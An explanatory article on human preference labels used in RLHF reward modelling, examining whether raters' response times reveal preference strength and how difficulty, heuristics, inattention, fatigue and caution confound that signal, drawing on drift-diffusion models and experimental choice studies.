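# Separating preference strength from difficulty, inattention and fatigue in human labels

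## What does a preference label record, and what might its timing add?

A preference label records which of two options a person judged better. Companies that build chatbots collect many such labels by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better. They then use the labels to train the chatbot to give responses more like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). We call the people who give the labels raters; other names in the literature are annotators, labelers and crowdworkers.

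A preference label usually records only which of two options the rater preferred. Labeling software could also log the response time, from when the comparison appears to when the answer is recorded. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so some researchers have proposed inferring the strength of a preference from the response time. But a quick answer may also come from a rule of thumb or a careless click, and a slow one from a difficult text, tiredness or a break.

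### How raters compare two responses

Most companies do not publish their labelling procedures. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published its full human preference data together with how it collected them. Language models now supply much of the feedback that raters once gave, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

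*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, documents its labelling procedure better than most. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions labelled over 40,000 pairs of responses. The rater reads a conversation with a chatbot, about 2,600 characters long on average, and then two candidates for the chatbot's next turn, about 1,700 characters each. The rater marks one candidate as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or marks that neither is valid, and writes a sentence or two of justification. Raters may search the internet but may not consult a language model. Three to five raters judge each pair independently. The researchers then keep the three grades that are closest together, drop the pair if those three are still far apart, and otherwise average them.

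Other interfaces ask for less. Some chatbots show an ordinary user two responses side by side and wait for one click.

### How a reward model learns from the choices

The labels go into a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a response. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

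$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log P$ over all labels, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. The trained reward model then scores new responses, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that score higher.

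A fitted reward model therefore contains preference strengths as score gaps, but no single label determines them. For one comparison, $-\log P$ keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite whether the rater was adamant or nearly indifferent. The gaps stay finite because the model has to fit many comparisons with the same parameters. If raters pick the politer of two otherwise similar responses 73% of the time, the fitted model scores the politer one about one unit higher. The gaps reflect how consistently raters choose across similar pairs, and they can be badly wrong for any particular pair.

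Grades such as "much better" could record preference strength, but developers commonly discard them and keep only which response won. Lambert reports that Meta used the grades for its language model Llama 2, adding a term that required a larger score gap between responses when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

### Why the direction is not enough

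Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine. The chatbot can refer the user to a pharmacist, which is never harmful, or state a dose, which will be right 95% of the time and dangerously wrong 5% of the time. Raters agree that a correct dose is better than a referral and that a referral is better than a wrong dose. If a referral has a utility of 0, a wrong dose −10 and a correct dose 1, stating a dose has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the chatbot should state it. If a correct dose is worth only 0.2, the expected utility is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.31, so the chatbot should refer the user. The raters' pairwise labels of these outcomes are the same in both cases. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) begins its argument for measuring preference strength with a choice of this form, between an action that is usually good but occasionally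 catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre.

They also give a reason unrelated to risk, which is that knowing preference strengths reduces the number of labels needed. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then B must be better than C, so the rater doesn't need to compare B and C.

The same problem arises when a developer chooses between whole models. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models compared on three prompts. The first wins on two prompts through better spelling and style, gains they value at 0.2 each. The second wins on the third by correcting a medical error, a gain they value at 100. A developer who counted wins would choose the wrong model. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can pick the best available model in every case.

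Developers could estimate the strength of a preference by repeating each comparison and counting the choices. This works tolerably for weak preferences, but strong ones require a great many repetitions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, twenty independent choices would be unanimous 38% of the time at a utility gap of 3 and 87% of the time at a gap of 5, so a unanimous result does little to distinguish the two gaps. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that the information a choice carries about the size of the utility difference shrinks towards zero as the preference grows stronger. Real datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum observe.

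They also raise an objection that more repetitions would not resolve. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choices come out close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns them the same gap, but how consistently people choose is different from how much the choice matters to them. Using speed to measure strength has the same problem, because a spelling mistake is also quick to spot.

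### Five causes of fast and slow answers

*Preference strength* is how much better one response is than the other for the rater, meaning both the size and the sign of the utility difference. "Better" must mean better once the rater has understood both responses, because otherwise strength would depend on how much the rater happened to read.

*Difficulty* is how much reading, knowledge and thought it takes to find out which option is better. Two long mathematical proofs, one with a fatal error near the end, are very difficult to compare, yet a rater who finds the error will overwhelmingly prefer the other proof. Two greetings that differ by an exclamation mark are easy to compare and leave most people close to indifferent. Difficulty also depends on the rater, since a pharmacist can check a dose at a glance and a layperson may need to look it up.

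A *heuristic* is a shortcut that uses little of the available information, such as choosing the longer response. Lambert lists length, formatting habits and the opening words of a response among the known sources of bias in preference data. A rater who relies on a heuristic still looks at the responses, and may well be right much of the time, because longer answers are sometimes better.

*Inattention* means answering without processing the content. An inattentive answer can be quick, as when a rater clicks through a batch to get paid, or slow, as when a rater takes a phone call halfway through and then guesses. A rater who takes the call and then reads both responses properly also has a long response time, but was not inattentive.

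*Fatigue* is a decline in attention or performance that comes from time spent on the task. It is a change within one person, so detecting it requires comparing that person's earlier and later answers. Fatigue also works partly through the other causes, since a tired rater may read more slowly, start to choose by response length, or stop reading.

### An answer in 6 seconds and an answer in 180

Suppose raters compare two 80-word responses to a 20-word question, and the median rater answers in 50 seconds. That is plausible, because reading the text alone takes 45 seconds at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. One rater answers in 6 seconds and another in 180.

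| Cause | Answer in 6 seconds | Answer in 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | The rater strongly dislikes something visible at once, such as a condescending first line | The rater finds the responses almost equally good and keeps weighing them |
| Difficulty | The rater knows the subject and sees immediately which answer is wrong | The rater has to reread a passage or look up a fact |
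| Heuristic | The rater picks the longer response | The rater starts carefully, gives up and picks the longer response |
| Inattention | The rater clicks without reading | The rater wanders off, comes back and guesses |
| Fatigue | Late in a session, the rater has stopped reading | Late in a session, the rater keeps losing the thread |
| None of the five | The rater always skims and answers quickly | The rater always reads slowly, or took a break and then read with care |

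In 6 seconds a person can read about 24 words, which covers the question and the start of one response, so a rater who answers that fast almost certainly did not read everything. The label may still be useful, because sometimes a glance is enough. In Whitfill and Slocum's data, one model answered a request for common data structures with a proper list, and another answered with the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". But most raters would judge such a pair quickly. If the median time for a pair is 50 seconds, strong preference can explain a 6-second label only if that rater saw or cared about something that most others did not.

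Raters' habitual speed alone can produce large differences in labeling time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters each judged 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six dimensions. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest rater kept a steady pace throughout, and an analysis that left out one rater at a time found no anomalous skew from that rater's labels. But reading a thousand words in 108 seconds requires more than nine words a second, even with no time spent on the ratings, so this rater was probably skimming. The analysis makes it unlikely that the labels were junk, but it can't establish how much of the stories the rater took in.

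What counts as a fast response depends on the length and difficulty of the material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to make a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately challenging question, so 180 seconds would have been fast. The 419-second figure excludes times far from the median, which the researchers removed to limit the influence of breaks and distractions. This filter would also remove the time of a rater who spent 15 minutes genuinely undecided.

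### Other signals of strength, and what they cost

Instead of inferring preference strength from timing, we can ask raters to grade it with labels such as "slight" and "clear". This requires an extra judgement from the rater, and different groups of raters use the grades differently. Wang and colleagues found that raters from one vendor mostly gave firm grades, while those from another, who labelled the pairs in languages other than English, gave tentative grades more often. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts. The grades do seem to carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small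 enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Sliders let raters give finer answers, but Li and colleagues warn that such devices complicate the interface and require more thought. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would hypothetically pay to swap the worse response for the better one. The raters informally estimated that this added 6 to 10% to the time per label.

Agreement between raters is another signal, but it requires several labels for every pair. It also mixes weak preferences with conflicting ones, because two strong, opposite preferences can average out to look like indifference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and finds that in 24% of pairs raters disagreed about which response was better and not all of their preferences were slight.

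Recording response times requires no extra work from the rater, and it might help in the cases where choices are least informative. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product they see. The skips all look alike, but a customer who skips at once probably likes the product less than one who hesitates. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide.

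*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) calls response times "essentially free to record" but reports that the standard preference datasets for language models do not include them. At least one public dataset, MultiPref, does include the time each rater spent. It has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the recorded time covers more than the choice itself, because raters also graded the strength of each preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons.

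## Why would a stronger preference produce a faster answer?

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a running total of evidence. A rater comparing two responses might notice that response A opens more clearly, then that response B gives an example, then that response A gets a date wrong. Each observation moves the total towards A or B, and the rater answers once the total is far enough to one side. If A is much better, most observations favour it and the total gets there quickly. If the two are about equally good, the observations largely cancel out and the rater takes longer to answer.

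The statistician Abraham Wald introduced this procedure in 1945 as an efficient way to decide between two hypotheses from noisy data, and cognitive scientists later applied it to human choices. According to Krajbich's encyclopedia entry *The Drift Diffusion Model* (2026), under reasonable assumptions no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average.

### From reading to choosing

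In the simplest version of the model, a rater answers in four steps.

1. *Encoding.* The rater perceives and reads the options. This is part of the non-decision time, which also includes moving the mouse at the end.
2. *Accumulation.* The evidence starts at zero. After a time $t$ it stands at $E(t) = vt + B(t)$, where $v$ is the drift rate and $B(t)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $t$.
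3. *Stopping.* There is a barrier at $+a$ and another at $-a$. Accumulation stops when the evidence first reaches either of them.
4. *Choice.* The rater chooses A at the upper barrier and B at the lower one.

The drift rate $v$ is the average evidence for A per unit of time. The model sets it equal to the utility difference between the options, so its size is the preference strength. The barrier $a$ is the rater's response caution, or how much evidence the rater requires before answering. If A is the better option, the model gives

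$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, and $\tanh(av)$ is also the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. The second formula follows from the first. Evidence grows by $v$ per unit of time on average, so the average total when the rater decides is $v$ times the mean decision time. That total is always either $a$ or $-a$, so its average is also $a\tanh(av)$. Setting these two expressions equal and dividing by $v$ gives the mean time. A perfectly indifferent rater, with $v = 0$, still decides because noise eventually carries the total to a barrier, and the mean time is $a^2$.

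The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of $2av$. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) therefore point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that a developer who ignores response times and fits an ordinary reward model is already using the part of the drift-diffusion model that predicts choices. The score gap is twice the product of caution and preference strength, so it grows when raters have a stronger preference and also when they are more careful.

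### What time adds when the choices agree

In the table below, the barrier is 1 and the drift rate varies. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it were ten seconds, a mean time of 0.33 would be 3.3 seconds.

| Drift rate | Probability of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Untimed choices as informative as one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
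| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.17 | 6,800 |

Between a drift of 3 and a drift of 6 the choices barely change, but the mean decision time halves.

The last column compares Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, here the drift rate. With a known barrier, a choice alone carries information $a^2(1 - \tanh^2(av))$. A choice together with its decision time carries information equal to the mean decision time, $(a/v)\tanh(av)$. As preferences grow stronger, the information from choices alone shrinks exponentially, while the information from choices and times shrinks only in proportion to $1/v$. For weak preferences the two are almost the same, so timing adds very little. The same two quantities appear in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* as the weights that determine how precisely utilities can be estimated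 without and with decision times, respectively.

These gains depend on the model being correct and on knowing the decision time exactly. In practice we measure response time, which also includes non-decision time, such as reading. Researchers who study choices between pictures often treat non-decision time as a constant, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. If a rater reads four words a second, 12 extra words in a pair of responses would add three seconds, enough to hide a three-second reduction in decision time from a strong preference.

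A single decision time is also very noisy. In the model, a slow answer is good evidence of near-indifference, but a fast answer is only modest evidence of a strong preference. With a barrier of 1, about 61% of decisions at a drift of 3 (a strong preference) finish within a third of a time unit, compared with 17% at a drift of 0.2 (a weak one), so decisions this fast are between three and four times as likely when the preference is strong. Decisions that take longer than one time unit make up 36% of those at the weak drift and less than 1% of those at the strong one, so they are about 40 times as likely when the preference is weak. Real raters also take breaks and look things up, which makes slow answers less informative than they are in the model.

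### The hasty rater and the careful rater

Decision times depend on the rater's caution as well as the strength of the preference. A hasty rater with a barrier of 0.5 and a drift of 1 has a mean decision time of 0.5 × tanh(0.5) = 0.23. A careful rater with a barrier of 1 and a drift of 3 averages 0.33. The careful rater's preference is three times as strong, but the hasty rater answers faster, so anyone judging by speed alone would think the hasty rater's preference was stronger.

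Choice frequencies produce the opposite error. The hasty rater picks the better option 73% of the time, and the careful rater picks it 99.8% of the time. These rates correspond to Bradley–Terry score gaps of 1 and 6, so the careful rater's preference seems six times as strong.

Caution distorts the two measures in opposite directions, so multiplying them cancels its effect. Choice frequencies give the product $av$, which is 0.5 for the hasty rater. Dividing the difference between the two choice probabilities by the mean decision time gives the ratio $v/a$, which is 0.46/0.23 = 2. Multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives $v^2 = 1$, so the calculation recovers the hasty rater's true drift of 1. For the careful rater, it gives 3 × 3 = 9 and a drift of 3. But this method requires choice frequencies and average times for each rater, and a single label provides neither. Some estimators use only the ratio, which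 is not enough to compare raters. A still hastier rater with a barrier of 0.25 and a drift of 1 has a ratio of 4, which is higher than the careful rater's 3 despite the lower drift.

Even the full calculation assumes that all raters have the same amount of noise. Evidence has no natural unit, so researchers usually fix the noise at a constant and measure everything else relative to it. Doubling a rater's noise, drift and barrier together would not change their choices or times. We therefore estimate how clearly a rater can tell the options apart, and Krajbich writes that this reflects the person's ability as well as the options.

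*The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time* (Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that varied how cautiously people chose. Eight students, who had not eaten for three hours, rated 50 snacks on a scale from −2 to 2. They then made 750 choices between pairs of snacks when asked to choose only once they were sure, and 750 when asked to choose as quickly as possible. The two pictures appeared for 20 milliseconds, and the students chose by looking left or right. At the end, they had to eat the snack they had picked in one randomly selected trial.

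Stronger preferences produced faster answers, but time pressure weakened the effect. Without time pressure, the students took 616 milliseconds on average when the ratings differed by one point and 517 when they differed by four. Under pressure, they took 433 and 401, a difference about a third as large. Even the weakest preferences under pressure produced faster answers than the strongest ones without it, so ranking all the answers together by speed would mostly show which instructions the student had received.

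Milosavljevic and colleagues fitted a version of the model that lets the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from trial to trial. Under time pressure, the average barrier fell from 0.102 to 0.060, and it fell for all eight students. Drift per point of rating difference hardly changed, from 0.123 without pressure to 0.127 with it. We would expect this if hurrying changes people's caution but not their preferences. In a separate fit, the drift rate rose almost linearly with the rating difference, which supports the assumption that drift measures preference strength.

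The students also differed under identical instructions. Without time pressure, one student averaged 436 milliseconds and chose the higher-rated snack 76% of the time, while another averaged 811 milliseconds and chose it 98% of the time. The faster student's fitted drift was about half that of the slower one, and the barrier was less than a third as high. So hasty and careful raters like those in the example exist even in a small group doing the same simple task. Comparing raw labeling times between raters is therefore unsafe without other information about how careful each rater is.

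### Inferring preferences from times alone

If speed reflects strength well enough, we should be able to work out what people prefer without seeing their choices. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) made an early attempt to infer how patient people are from how long they took to choose between money now and money later. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, applied the same approach to individuals, across several kinds of choice.

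In one example, Anne and Bob both prefer $40 in two weeks to $25 today. Anne answers in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Anne probably finds waiting more attractive and is probably the more patient of the two. If we don't see what they chose, a quick answer shows only that a person is far from indifferent, not whether that person is very patient or very impatient. We can find out by asking a second question with the later payment raised to $50. This makes the choice easier for a patient person, who should answer faster, and harder for an impatient one, who should answer more slowly.

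Konovalov and Krajbich analysed four datasets:

| Choice | People | Choices per person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble or sure amount, with questions adapted to earlier answers | 61 | 30 | None |
| Gamble or sure amount, same questions for everyone | 39 | 276 | None |
| $25 today or more later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds |
| Fairer or more selfish division of money | 30 | 120 | 10 seconds |

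The researchers used all of each person's choices to estimate a preference parameter, such as how strongly the person dislikes losses, and then compared the person's response times against it. In every dataset, people were slowest on questions where their own parameter implied indifference between the options.

The most relevant test for preference labels used one answer per person. All 61 people in the first dataset began with the same question, whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who answered faster tended to be more averse to losses over the whole experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was 0.41, but with so few people it could be due to chance. A correlation of about 0.4 is useful for ranking a group, but the ranking would misplace many individuals.

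The inference improved with more answers. Konovalov and Krajbich fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's response times without using the choices. The model gave everyone the same barrier, and the resulting parameters correlated with those estimated from choices at between 0.36 and 0.57. When they gave each person a separate barrier, non-decision time and drift scale, three of the four correlations rose, to between 0.53 and 0.74, but one fell to 0.09. They also had to exclude people whose parameters the method could not determine, including 16 of 39 in the dataset on waiting for money.

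A much simpler method did better than the first model in every dataset. It takes the slowest tenth of a person's answers, calculates for each question the parameter value at which someone would be indifferent, and averages those values. The correlations were between 0.44 and 0.71. The method did not work with a random tenth of the answers, which fits the model's prediction that slow answers contain most of the information.

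This method depends on knowing in advance who would be indifferent between the two options in each question. A person choosing between $25 today and $40 in 30 days is indifferent if they discount the future at 2% a day without compounding, which we can calculate from the amounts and the delay. There is no such calculation for a choice between two explanations of photosynthesis. The choices also took only 1 to 3 seconds on average, and Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower and more complex decisions.

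Their data also suggest that slow labels are less reliable. In two of the datasets, people answered every question twice, and the first answers they later reversed had taken longer than those they repeated. The median times were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds in the gambling task, and 1.36 and 1.17 seconds in the choice between money now and money later. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the estimated difference in value between the options.

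The simplest drift-diffusion model does not predict that slow answers to a given question will be less consistent than quick ones, because decision time and choice are statistically independent once the drift and the barrier are fixed. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff dealt with a similar mismatch between model and data in 1978 by letting the drift vary between trials. When the options happen to seem closer than usual, the person is slower and more likely to choose differently from usual. A slow label may therefore reflect how close the options seemed on that occasion more than how close the rater would usually find them.

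### Recovering preferences without assuming a form of noise

The drift-diffusion model assumes normally distributed noise and fixed barriers. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask what we could learn from response times under much weaker assumptions. They suppose that the utility difference a person perceives between two options varies from one occasion to the next around a true average. The person chooses whichever option seems better at the time, and always answers faster when the perceived difference is larger. They assume that speed changes continuously with the perceived difference, but they don't assume a particular formula for that relation or a particular distribution for the variation.

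Without response times, choice frequencies do not establish even which option has the higher average utility for a person. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of winning 20. The person's appetite for risk fluctuates, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But they sometimes prefer the gamble by as much as 2.31 units of utility, and they never prefer the sure payment by more than 0.83. On average, the gamble is worth slightly more to them. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model would give the opposite result, because the model assumes that the noise is symmetric.

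Times can expose this kind of asymmetry. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the fractions of A choices and B choices that take no longer than $t$. The theorem states that A is at least as good as B on average if

$$p\,F_A(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The condition is that people must have chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline. Suppose a rater could judge the same pair afresh 100 times and chose A 70 times. If A is ahead among the answers given within 10 seconds, within 20 seconds and within every other limit, A is the better option for that rater. If most of the answers within 10 seconds were for B, the condition fails. The B choices might come from rare but very strong preferences, so we can't use the theorem to conclude which option is better.

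The proof relies on larger perceived differences producing faster choices. When someone chooses within 10 seconds, the perceived difference in favour of their choice was above some threshold, which is the same for A and B. If A has been chosen more often than B by every deadline, then for every threshold, differences above it favour A at least as often as B. The average difference therefore can't favour B.

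For each pair, the theorem requires knowing how often people choose each option and the full distribution of response times for each choice. Both options must be chosen at least sometimes. Datasets with one to five labels per pair have far too little data for this. Researchers could pool many raters and treat the result as an average preference, but then the same relation between difference and speed has to hold for all of them. If the raters who prefer B also tend to answer hastily, B may lead at the early deadlines for reasons unrelated to preference strength. The theorem still holds when the times contain independent random noise, provided the noise does not systematically reverse the relation.

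This first result concerns only which option is better. To compare strengths, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric. They then show that the right measure is a percentile of the response times that depends on the choice frequencies, rather than the mean or median. If a rater chooses A over C 80% of the time, the measure is the 25th percentile (0.2/0.8) of the times of the A choices. If the same rater chooses B over C 60% of the time, it is the 67th percentile (0.4/0.6) of the times of the B choices. If the time for A is shorter, the rater prefers A to B, even if no one has asked the rater to compare them.

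With the stronger assumption that the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair, response times can predict how often a rater would choose A over B. Suppose the rater chooses A over C 90% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. We first find how long it takes for a fraction 1/(2 × 0.75), or two thirds, of the choices of B over C to be made. Say it is 20 seconds. If 70% of the choices of A over C are also made within 20 seconds, the predicted probability of choosing A over B is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The Bradley–Terry model would predict 75% from the same choice frequencies, because it assumes the noise is logistic instead of using response times. In a 2020 revision, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their tools to an experimental dataset and reported that the predictions were remarkably accurate.

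They also show that both the drift-diffusion model and the standard models with symmetric noise always produce data that satisfy their condition. A developer who is confident in the Bradley–Terry model and has plenty of choices for every pair would therefore learn nothing more from response times. Response times help when choices are scarce, as they are in preference datasets, or when the assumed form of noise may be wrong.

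### Datasets in which the relation is weak

All these methods rely on people answering faster when their preference is stronger, but this is truer of some tasks than others. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, tested it on 14 public datasets containing 199,157 choices between gambles by 1,388 people. They fitted a drift-diffusion model whose drift rate came from cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people value risky options. Response times fell considerably more with preference strength in some datasets than in others, and the model fitted the times better in the datasets where they fell more.

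The model fit rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble or chose between simple gambles, but satisfactorily when they chose between two gambles that each had more than one non-zero outcome. Konovalov and Krajbich's gambling questions, which offered a choice between a lottery and a sure amount, look more like the tasks with a poor fit. The two findings are compatible, because response times can fall enough with preference strength to rank people roughly even if the model gets the details of the times wrong. But they make it risky to assume that a correlation found in one task will hold in another.

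Hellmann and Pachur also compared the preferences they estimated from choices and times with those from a model that used only choices. The two sets agreed fairly closely, with concordance correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). This held even where the model described the times poorly, so its errors about the times did not badly distort the estimated preferences. The agreement is limited support for using times, though, because both models used the same choices, and about 140 choices per person could largely determine the preferences on their own. In a dataset with one label per pair, a wrong model of the times could distort the estimates more.

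Pairs of chatbot responses are more like the complex gambles than the simple ones because each option has several features to weigh. They are also far longer than the description of a gamble. Hellmann and Pachur conclude that a full account of response times would have to model how people acquire information as well as how they decide, and a rater comparing two long texts acquires that information by reading.

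## When is a slow answer a sign of difficulty and not of a weak preference?

A rater may be slow because two responses are about equally good, or because it takes a long time to work out which is better. Response times alone can't separate these explanations, because the drift rate depends on both the size of the utility difference and how clearly the rater can see it.

### Signal and noise

The simplest drift-diffusion model gives every comparison the same amount of noise. If the noise can differ between comparisons, the evidence at time $t$ is $E(t) = \mu t + \sigma B(t)$, where $\mu$ is the utility difference and $\sigma$ is the noise. If a rater knows the size of both but not which option is better, the log odds that A is better are $2\mu E(t)/\sigma^2$. When A is in fact better, the log odds rise over one unit of time by $2(\mu/\sigma)^2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $2\mu/\sigma$.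 Both quantities depend only on the signal-to-noise ratio $\mu/\sigma$, which *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) uses to measure how complex a problem is.

One pair of responses might have a utility difference of 4 and noise of 4, and another a utility difference of 1 and noise of 1. A rater who answers once they are 88% sure will be right 88% of the time and take 0.76 time units on average for both pairs. The first preference is four times as strong as the second, but collecting more choices and response times would never reveal this.

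The example assumes that the rater waits for the same level of confidence on both pairs. If the rater instead waited for the same total of evidence, extra noise would make the total reach a barrier sooner, so the noisier of two otherwise identical comparisons would get faster and less accurate answers.

### Six dollars, two jobs and a hidden error

Almost anyone offered a choice between $6 and $5 takes the $6 at once. The utility difference is tiny, but there is almost no noise, so the ratio of difference to noise is very high. A person choosing between two job offers may take weeks, even if one job would turn out to be far better. Salary, colleagues and prospects are hard to weigh against each other, and the person can only guess at some of them. Someone who inferred preference strength from speed would wrongly conclude that the extra dollar mattered more than the better job.

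The job offers might be nearly equal, which would also slow the choice. And because so much depends on the choice, it is worth more thought. A large utility difference can therefore slow a decision by making a mistake more harmful.

Suppose a rater compares two technical answers of 600 words each, and the second contains a serious error at word 540. At four words a second, the rater reaches the error after 285 seconds, and then strongly prefers the first answer. If the same error had been in the opening sentence of the answer the rater read first, the rater might have noticed it within ten seconds. The preference would be equally strong, but the response time could be almost 30 times shorter, because it depends mostly on where the error is.

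This example also violates the assumption of a constant drift rate. Until the rater reaches the error, the evidence may favour neither answer or even favour the faulty one, and then it shifts abruptly towards the other. A rater who stops after 200 seconds never sees the error and may choose the faulty answer in good faith.

### Length and missing expertise

Longer responses take more time to read and give the rater more points to compare, and those points often favour different responses. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* reports that a plain choice between two long answers took 419 seconds, and notes that one response is rarely better than the other in every respect. Its raters agreed only moderately about which was better, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

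Raters in that study who also highlighted what they liked and disliked, and ticked reasons for each highlight, took 455 seconds, only 36 more than raters who just chose an answer. On average they marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 reasons per pair. That is too much extra work for 36 seconds, so the marking probably replaced some of the thinking that a plain choice requires. The researchers suggest that the plain choice was already difficult because raters had to read both answers carefully and work out their reasons.

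Missing expertise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, since a layperson learns less from each sentence of a technical answer than an expert does. Gonçalves shows that this may make laypeople faster. In the model, people prefer to answer sooner, and those who can see how hard a problem is decide how much confidence is worth waiting for. They become confident quickly if the problem is easy and give up quickly if it is nearly hopeless.

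The table below applies Gonçalves's equations to a rater for whom choosing the better option is worth ten units of time.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Probability of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.52 |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 0.25 |

The raters with ratios of 0.2 and 3.2 take equally long, but the first is almost guessing and the second is almost always right. If an expert's ratio on some pair is 0.7 and a layperson's is 0.2, the expert takes more than five times as long. On easier pairs, the layperson takes longer. Gonçalves compares this to exams, where students who hand in their work early tend to have done either very well or very badly.

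In this model, decisions take much longer when more is at stake. At a ratio of 1, the mean decision time is 1.17 if a correct choice is worth ten units of time, but only 0.06 if it is worth one. A rater paid per label may have almost nothing to gain from being right, unlike someone choosing a job.

People give up early on hard problems only if they recognise them as hard. Gonçalves (2026) emphasises in a later version of the paper that if people do not adjust to the complexity of a problem, their response times rise with it. A layperson might give up at once on a page of unfamiliar equations because it is obviously difficult, but read all of a fluent essay because it looks easy, and still miss a subtle error in it.

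### Conflicting attributes and uncertain values

One chatbot response can be more helpful than another but also more dangerous. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that such tradeoffs make options hard to compare even when one is much better. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. A comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect.

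They illustrate this with phone plans. Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. One alternative costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and another costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. For someone who uses about 11.4 gigabytes a month, both alternatives cost about $50 and plan Y costs about $62, so the saving is nearly the same. But the first alternative is obviously better than plan Y, because it adds five cents to the monthly fee and takes a dollar off every gigabyte. To see that the $32 plan is also better, the customer has to estimate their data use and do some arithmetic.

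Shubatt and Yang tested their measures on large sets of choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the most pronounced tradeoffs than on those with the least. The measures also strongly predicted response times. Closeness to indifference did not fully explain these results, which is good evidence that difficulty slows people down even apart from the effect of weak preference.

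Snack choices show the opposite pattern. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) cites several studies in which people chose faster when each option was better on a different attribute, such as one snack being tastier and the other healthier. Perhaps people choosing a snack can decide that they care about taste today, while people comparing phone plans have to add up the costs. If so, conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would slow down a rater who weighs the two, but not one who always puts safety first.

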